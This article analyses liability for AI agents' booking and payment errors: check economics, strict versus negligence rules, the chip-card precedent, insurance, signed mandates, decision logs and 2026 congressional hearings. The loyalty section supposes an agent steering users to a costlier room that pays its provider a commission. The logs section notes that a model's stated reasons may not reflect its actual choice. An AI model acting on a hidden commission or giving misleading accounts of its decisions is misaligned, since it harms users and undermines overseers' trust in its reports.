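Let k be the cost of the check per booking, c the share of errors it catches, p the error rate and L the loss from each error. The expected cost per booking is:

k + (1 − c)pL

The check is worth running if k is less than cpL. With the numbers above, it has to catch at least 18% of errors. A check that catches 60% is well worth running, but one that catches 10% costs more than it saves.

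The 60% check still leaves a loss of $112, and who bears it depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a provider that ran the usual check is not liable, so users bear the loss. Under strict liability, the provider pays for every error, even if it was careful.

Strict liability gives the provider more reason to improve its checks than negligence does. Suppose a better check costs 12 cents per booking and catches 95% of errors, lowering the total cost per 1,000 bookings from $162 to $134. A strictly liable provider would save that $28 by switching. Under a negligence rule, the same provider would spend an extra $70 and save nothing, unless a court or regulator had already made the better check the standard.

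False alarms can cancel the benefit of a check. If the 60% check also flags 100 good bookings in every 1,000, and the user spends $1 reviewing each, the total cost rises from $162 to $262, which is barely better than having no check.

### What if the instructions were vague?

If the user never mentioned refunds, comparing the booking with the instructions reveals no error. One more word from the user would have prevented the mistake, so the user seems to be the party who could have prevented it most easily.

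But the user may not have thought about refunds, while the provider knows that many hotels sell both refundable and non-refundable rates and can program the agent to ask. Suppose each question takes 10 cents' worth of the user's time, and the agent asks only before booking a non-refundable room, which happens 200 times in 1,000 bookings. The questions cost $20 in total and could prevent a $280 loss.

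A sensible rule would therefore assign the loss based on what the agent asked. The user should bear it if they told the agent that any rate was fine, and the provider should bear it if the agent never asked about a common term that matters to many buyers. The user should also bear losses that are a matter of taste, like the dull hotel, because neither a check nor a question would reliably prevent them.

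### The chip-card precedent

Wagman's model for setting liability in advance is the card industry's switch to chips. A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a criminal who copies it can make a working counterfeit card, whereas a chip produces a new code each time. The switch required banks to issue chip cards and shops to buy terminals that could read them. In the United States, the bank usually bore the loss from counterfeit cards used in shops, so many shops had little reason to pay for new terminals.

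In October 2015, the card networks changed the rule for who pays for counterfeit card fraud at most US shops. If a criminal used a counterfeit of a chip card at a shop that couldn't read chips, the shop's side now bore the loss. If the bank had never issued a chip card, the loss stayed with the bank. Nobody had to investigate how the criminal got the data, because the rule depended only on whether the original card had a chip and whether the terminal could read it.

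A similar rule for agents could work like this:

- The provider pays if its agent sent no signed mandate with the payment.
- The hotel pays if it received a mandate that required a refundable rate and sold a non-refundable room anyway.
- The issuer pays if it approved a payment outside limits it had received.
- The user pays if everyone else did their part.

This would give each company a reason to support mandates. But unlike a terminal, which either reads chips or doesn't, a provider can support mandates perfectly and still run an agent with poor judgment. The last rule would leave the user with losses caused by that poor judgment, so it must be combined with the provider's duty to ask about important terms.

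Card networks can impose rules on banks, and on sellers through their banks. They can bind an agent provider only if it signs up, for example when it registers an agent. Losses can also move to payments the rule does not cover. After the US introduced chip cards, criminals turned to online purchases, where the chip does not help. A provider that disliked a card network's liability rule could direct its agents to pay with stablecoins.

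Product liability law, which Wagman also cites, is a less useful precedent. It divides responsibility for a defective product among the companies that made and sold it, but in the United States it generally covers injuries and damage to other property, not purely financial losses such as a wasted $280. The EU's new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it also excludes purely financial losses.

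### Insurance, bonds and guarantees

The parties could also pool the losses. Wagman points out that insurers can price a risk once a rule assigns it to somebody. In the invented example, the premium would be 28 cents a booking plus the insurer's costs, perhaps 40 cents altogether. That would spare a user the sudden loss of $280. But insuring 1,000 bookings would cost $400, while the perfect check costs $50, so insurance makes most sense for the errors that checks miss. An insurer can encourage better checks by charging careful providers less.

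Insurance also works best when losses are independent. An agent that makes a million bookings in a 30-day month would normally make about 33 errors a day, costing its users $9,300. If a faulty update raised the error rate to one in 20 for a single day, the agent would make about 1,670 errors that day and cost its users $467,000, more than the $280,000 its errors normally cost in a month. If several providers use the same underlying model, their error rates could all rise on the same day.

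A provider could instead post a bond, which is money or a guarantee that a third party holds to pay valid claims. This helps when the provider is small, bankrupt or hard to find. A $100,000 bond would cover 357 claims of $280, or about a fifth of the claims from the faulty update. Someone would still have to decide which claims were valid.

Under a network guarantee, such as the protection from agent errors that American Express has announced, the card company covers the loss. The customer gets a quick answer from a company they already deal with. But if the company recovers the cost through fees on everyone, users of careful agents subsidize users of careless ones.

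### Intent and loyalty

Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, combines liability rules set in advance with a duty of loyalty and mandates that record intent.

Most current mandates record limits such as price, timing and product. Wagman wants them to include the user's priorities, the compromises the user would accept and when the agent must ask. One example is "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", which would have prevented the $280 booking. The seller's agent, the payment company and anyone who later arbitrates a dispute should be able to verify the relevant limits.

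The instruction to ask first is the most practical part, because ordinary code can enforce it if the hotel labels its rates. Priorities such as "close to the beach but not too expensive" are useful to an agent but harder to enforce, because reasonable people could disagree about whether a particular hotel qualifies. A detailed mandate would help settle clear disputes but leave many others open.

Revealing the user's instructions could also weaken the user's bargaining position. If a hotel's agent receives information that the user will pay up to $300, the hotel has little reason to offer $250. Wagman wants the parties to be able to verify a mandate without seeing more of the user's private instructions than necessary.

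The duty of loyalty addresses conflicts of interest. Suppose an agent can book either of two equally good refundable rooms, one for $250 and the other for $280, and the second pays the provider a $30 commission. An agent that books the second room may follow every instruction and still cost the user an extra $30. Wagman acknowledges that OpenAI took no share of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch but expects business models to change. The proposal draws on the rules for brokers and financial advisers, who must disclose conflicts of interest and act in the client's best interest.

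PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reported in September that a group of global banks had also warned about the safety of shopping through agents. In *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026), a transcript from Rep. Bill Foster's office, Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute asks who is owed fiduciary duties (the legal duties of loyalty and care) when an agent is involved in investment advice.

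A duty of loyalty would not help a user whose agent made an honest mistake. It would also be hard to enforce from a single purchase, since the provider could say that the $280 room had better reviews. Across thousands of purchases, a regulator would have good evidence of bias if the agent chose a room with a commission over an equally good, cheaper one 80% of the time.

### Who keeps the evidence?

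Each rule depends on different facts, and the agent provider would hold many of the records:

| Who pays | What someone has to prove | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The user, in every case | The user gave the agent access | The bank |
| The provider, if the agent broke its instructions | What the user asked for and what the agent bought | Mostly the provider |
| The seller, if it caused the mistake | What the seller's page or agent told the buyer's agent | The seller and the provider |
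| The bank, if it ignored a limit | Which limits the bank received before it paid | The bank and whoever sent the limits |
| The provider, if it was disloyal | Which offers the agent rejected and who paid the provider | The provider |
| An insurer or card network | Whatever the policy or guarantee requires | Usually the provider and the user |

Ashfords says a useful decision log would record what the user asked for, what the agent had permission to do at the time, which information it used, what it did at each stage, any red flags it came across, and why it did or didn't ask for confirmation. For the hotel room, the log would show whether the agent saw the word "refundable" and what the booking page looked like at the time.

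The log should also identify the version of the model, because an update can change how an agent interprets the same words. An investigator could then rerun the purchase with one sentence removed from the hotel's page and see whether the agent chose differently, as Louck and colleagues did in their tests. That would be better evidence than the model's explanation, since a model can give a plausible reason that did not affect its choice.

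Signed mandates are harder to alter than ordinary logs, but Klungness and colleagues point out that courts and regulators have not yet tested such mandates as records.

A provider that might have to pay has a reason to keep poor records. Suppose that, in 1,000 bookings, one user has a valid $280 claim and three others falsely say they asked for a refundable room. Keeping logs costs a cent a booking, or $10. If users must prove their claims, a provider with logs pays $290, including storage, while one without logs pays nothing.

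The incentive reverses if the provider must pay whenever it cannot produce the log. A provider without logs would then pay all four claims, or $1,120, while one with logs would still pay $290. This seems the best rule for any dispute where the provider controls the evidence. The provider could also send the user a signed hash of the log at the time of purchase, which would let the user detect later changes to the log but not anything left out from the start.

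Detailed logs create a privacy risk because, as Ashfords warns, they can contain information about spending habits, business relationships and financial vulnerability. A provider could reduce the risk by deleting most of a log once the time for disputes has passed, but if an agent books a June hotel stay in January, the provider could have to keep the full log for most of a year.

### Who would write the rules?

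FS Vector's *Agentic Payments* (2026) introduces a June white paper by the Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards and Meta. The white paper applies agency law to agents' payments and uses intent mandates and card tokens to define an agent's authority. One of the two organizations' aims is for industry to get ahead of "fragmented or rigid regulatory intervention".

Industry standards work well for identity and payment messages, because every company gains if its systems can communicate with others. Wagman thinks they are much weaker on liability, because each company would prefer that another bear the loss. Ashfords sees the same problem in contracts. The AI provider, the wallet, the bank and the seller can each describe itself as a minor technical intermediary, so every contract refers the user to someone else. Ashfords recommends that the companies agree on how to divide losses, who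 keeps the decision record and when an agent must stop.

Congress has discussed payments by agents but was not considering a liability rule at its main hearing on the subject. The House Financial Services Committee heard from five witnesses on 2 September 2026, including Heath Tarbert, the president of Circle. The committee's memo for the hearing, *Strengthening the American Economy* (2026), lists only one bill, H.R. 7866, which concerns states' ability to opt out of part of a 1980 banking law and has nothing to do with agents.

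In written testimony to the committee, *Dollar Statecraft in the Internet Financial System*, Tarbert (2026) said that agents can start payments within mandates and spending limits set by people, but that this does not and should not remove human accountability. Tarbert also distinguished technical finality from legal finality. A blockchain can make a transfer irreversible, but commercial law, network rules, contracts and insolvency law still determine who bears a loss.

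At the hearing, Rep. Bryan Steil asked whether the smart contracts and settlement triggers for agents' stablecoin payments need more work, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money*. Tarbert agreed and said the industry was in the "early innings". Foster argued that any agent in finance must have a legally traceable person behind it. This requirement would help a user or seller find someone to sue but would not settle whether that person should pay.

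Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal bank regulators spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite.
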